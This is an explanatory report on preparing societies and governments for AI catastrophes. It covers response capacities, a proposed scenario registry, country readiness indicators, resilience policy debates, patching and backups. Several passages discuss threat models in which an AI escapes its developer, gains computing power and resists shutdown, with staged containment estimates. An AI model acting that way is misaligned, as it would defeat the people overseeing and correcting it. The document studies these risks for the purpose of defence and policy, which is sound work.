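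Good co-ordination would help in many crises but end few of them. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most of the rules. But when the researchers counted only capacities that could decide the outcome, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios. Cutting off a deployed AI system qualified in 32 per cent, more than any other capacity.

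Loss of control was the most demanding scenario, and the response to its most extreme case needed twelve of the thirteen capacities at once. If each independently had a 90 per cent chance of working, the chance of all twelve working would be about 28 per cent (0.9¹²). A government that had built ten of the twelve could still fail completely, so the first few investments may bring little benefit.

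In the "Winning the AGI Race" scenario, by contrast, none of the rated capacities was indispensable. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that either their list is incomplete or the problem falls outside emergency planning. The second explanation is plausible because the winner might gain power gradually, with no moment at which anyone would declare an emergency.

The researchers' cheapest recommendations are to name a lead institution for each kind of crisis in advance, and to check which working relationships with AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators already exist. Britain assessed all 23 of its national response capacities in 2026, but the researchers found no body responsible for working out which of them an AI crisis would require.

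### The coordination gap

Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) had argued in March that AI companies' plans have a similar gap. The companies explain when they will restrict their own models, but not how they, cloud providers and governments should act together if the restrictions fail. Even very good safeguards are likely to fail at some point. If they stop 99 per cent of attempts to get around them, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

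One of Mengesha's examples is a model that escapes from its developer but fails to improve itself. It isn't obvious whether this is an emergency. The developer, the government and the cloud company whose computers the model is using might each wait for another to act, or get in one another's way.

Mengesha attributes the gap to economic incentives. Everyone benefits when a company is ready for a crisis, but the company alone bears the cost of slowing down or keeping staff on standby. Firms also prefer vague plans, since precise promises limit what they can do later. Uncertainty makes co-operation even harder. In experiments modelled on climate agreements, players who did not know the threshold for catastrophe contributed too little to avoid it, although they wanted to co-operate and understood the stakes.

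Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a list of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and drills would test them. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act as promised. Parts of this proposal have precedents. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's scale for nuclear incidents gives officials in different countries a shared vocabulary.

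One country or group of companies could start such a registry without waiting for a global agreement. The registry could do harm, Mengesha warns, if organisations filed plans they could not carry out or treated a filed plan as sufficient preparation. Drills are the best protection against both problems because they show whether the person named in the plan can be reached.

### What 24 governments have in place

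*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, compares the readiness of 24 countries, including the United States, China, Britain and India. The researchers looked for public evidence of 130 specific arrangements, such as an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They grouped these into 22 indicators and placed each country in one of five tiers on each indicator, counting the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements". The comparison covers laws and institutions in place on 31 August 2026.

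| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Watching for signs of risk | About two-thirds |
| Responding to incidents and recovering from them | Around 40 per cent |
| Warning other countries and holding joint exercises | Fewer than 30 per cent |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Controlling how developers and users deploy AI | About a fifth |

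On these figures, governments are better at watching for AI risks than at responding to them. But the tiers measure formal arrangements and recorded actions, which are only a rough guide to how a country would perform. For example, a country can reach the second-highest tier for incident response with an emergency plan that covers AI, a formal arrangement for coordinating agencies, and a single exercise since 2024.

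Some countries may also be readier than they look, because the researchers could not count secret plans and left out military AI. They warn that a lack of public evidence does not prove a country has no arrangements. More than half of the 24 countries are high-income, and those countries did better overall, so worldwide figures would probably be lower.

### Defences outside the model

Some advocates of resilience want it to be a main defence against AI risks, not just a last resort. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) observed that most efforts to manage these risks tried to change how developers built AI and who could use it, and argued that societies also had to adapt to the AI they would get. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) went further, urging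 governments to put resilience at the centre of AI policy and reject "nonproliferation", meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands through licences, export controls or bans on downloadable models.

Their first argument is that a model often lacks the information to tell whether a request is harmful. A request for a persuasive email might come from a marketing department or from a fraudster who wants to trick an employee. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the fraud whichever model wrote the message. Similarly, a firm that sells synthetic DNA can screen its orders whether or not the customer had help from AI.

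They also think restrictions are brittle. A licensing system stops protecting people once somebody steals a model or learns to train a similar one cheaply, and training costs keep falling. If many businesses depend on the same few models, a flaw in one of them exposes all of its users, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. They therefore recommend measures that would help whichever forecast is right, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. But some of their other recommendations depend on a forecast. Releasing open models gives more people defensive tools, but Narayanan and Kapoor concede that it might also make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue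 such measures cautiously and be ready to change course. Anyone who expects superintelligence soon has a good reason to oppose these measures while accepting the rest.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) keep the emphasis on resilience, which they call the most neglected defence. They expect AI to continue improving quickly and assume that very capable models will stay widely available, but argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit how fast AI transforms society. That limit is less reassuring for defence than for jobs, because hospitals and utilities change slowly, while an attacker can use a new model the day it comes out.

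### Reporting, patching and backups

An incident report can help other organisations protect themselves against the same failure. The EU and California already require some AI incident reports, and New York will from January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues point out that these laws depend on the recipient being able to work out what happened and contain it. A report that a model has escaped, for example, is of little use to an agency with no power to shut down the computers running the model.

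Software patching shows how much work resilience can involve. According to the Washington Spectator's *Patch work* (2026), Microsoft's November security update dealt with 1,252 vulnerabilities. For each, security teams had to weigh the danger of an attack against the chance that the fix would disrupt other software. At 50 fixes a day, a team would need five working weeks to assess them all. Delay can do harm, as in May 2017, when the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI tends to favour defenders, who can use it to find their own flaws first, but this holds only if they can install fixes about as fast as AI finds the flaws.

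Software patching is hard to classify because its role depends on which event is meant. A patch prevents a break-in, but if the event is the arrival of an AI that is very good at hacking, the patch limits the damage afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor count both effects as resilience, so their concept is broader than Anderson's preparedness.

Backup systems are useful when an attack has already succeeded. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by going to the substations and operating the switches by hand. Greater reliance on automation could remove that option, because an operator that replaces its experienced staff with AI may have nobody left who knows how to run the plant without it. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to American infrastructure faster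 than anyone can guard against the risks.

Many small operators can't afford much protection. The Institute for Security and Technology's *100 Days Later* (2026) announces that recommendations from a 100-day project on water, power and emergency care are due on 9 December. In *Fragile Foundations*, an account of the project's launch, Ellis (2026) observes that the threats are cyberattacks but most of the fixes are in engineering. For instance, a valve that physically cannot open beyond a safe limit protects a water plant from both human and AI hackers.

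### Disasters that leave no survivors

Preparedness depends on survivors and working institutions, and extinction would leave neither. If Yudkowsky is right that the builders of a superintelligence get only one attempt, generators and rest centres will not help. Mengesha accepts that, for existential risk, spending on prevention "continues to dominate expected-value calculations".

Defenders of preparedness can argue that a catastrophe might come in stages. Before an AI could threaten everyone, it would probably have to escape, obtain computing power and resist attempts to shut it down, and people might contain it at any of these stages. If they had a 50% chance of containing it at each stage, and these chances were independent, one dangerous AI in eight would get through (0.5³). But an AI clever enough to beat the first defence would probably do better than average against the next. In the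 extreme case, where any AI that beats the first defence beats them all, half would get through.

The pilot study gives some support to the idea that governments could contain an early disaster. Nine of the thirteen capacities were useful in global catastrophes short of extinction. Existential scenarios added only four, all for containing AI through its computing power, the model itself, its deployment or the infrastructure around it, so a government that had prepared for lesser catastrophes would have few left to build. It would still need nearly everything to work at once, and it would have to act while people could still switch the machines off.

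The same capacities help in ordinary emergencies. A hospital that can work without its computers is better off after a ransomware attack, a storm or a faulty software update. That may be enough to justify the spending even for someone who thinks extinction would come without warning. But their objection still stands, because better care after a storm does not reduce the risk of extinction.

### Accepting a risk that someone could refuse

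Preparing for a disaster may also make people more willing to accept it. In 1980 the British government published *Protect and Survive*, a booklet on how households could shelter from a nuclear attack. The historian E. P. Thompson replied with the pamphlet *Protest and Survive*, which attacked civil defence for making nuclear war thinkable.

AI companies could benefit from a similar effect. In *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, Woollaston (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit behind OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". The money may do a lot of good, but it could also make the company's decision to keep building more powerful AI look more acceptable. Companies could benefit more directly from Mengesha's registry, because one suggested reward for a good response plan is lighter regulation.

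Whether this is a bad bargain depends on how much preparation reduces the damage from a disaster and how much more likely the disaster becomes because people feel safer. If the damage falls by a fraction *a* and the probability rises by a fraction *b*, the expected damage is (1 − *a*) × (1 + *b*) times what it was before. For example, if preparation cuts the damage by 30 per cent but the probability rises by half, the expected damage is 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times what it was, slightly worse than with no preparation. For extinction, *a* is close to zero, so almost any loosening of prevention makes things worse. It would therefore be dangerous to reward a plan for dealing with loss of control with lighter regulation, though that might be a fair reward for a plan that deals with power cuts.

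The worry that preparing for a risk means accepting it applies mainly to those with the power to refuse the risk. A hospital in Ethiopia cannot stop a company in San Francisco from training a model, so it gives up no chance of prevention by buying a generator. The American government could order American AI companies to slow down. If it pays for generators instead, it has chosen to let the risk continue, and it owes the public an explanation of that choice as well as a plan for power cuts.
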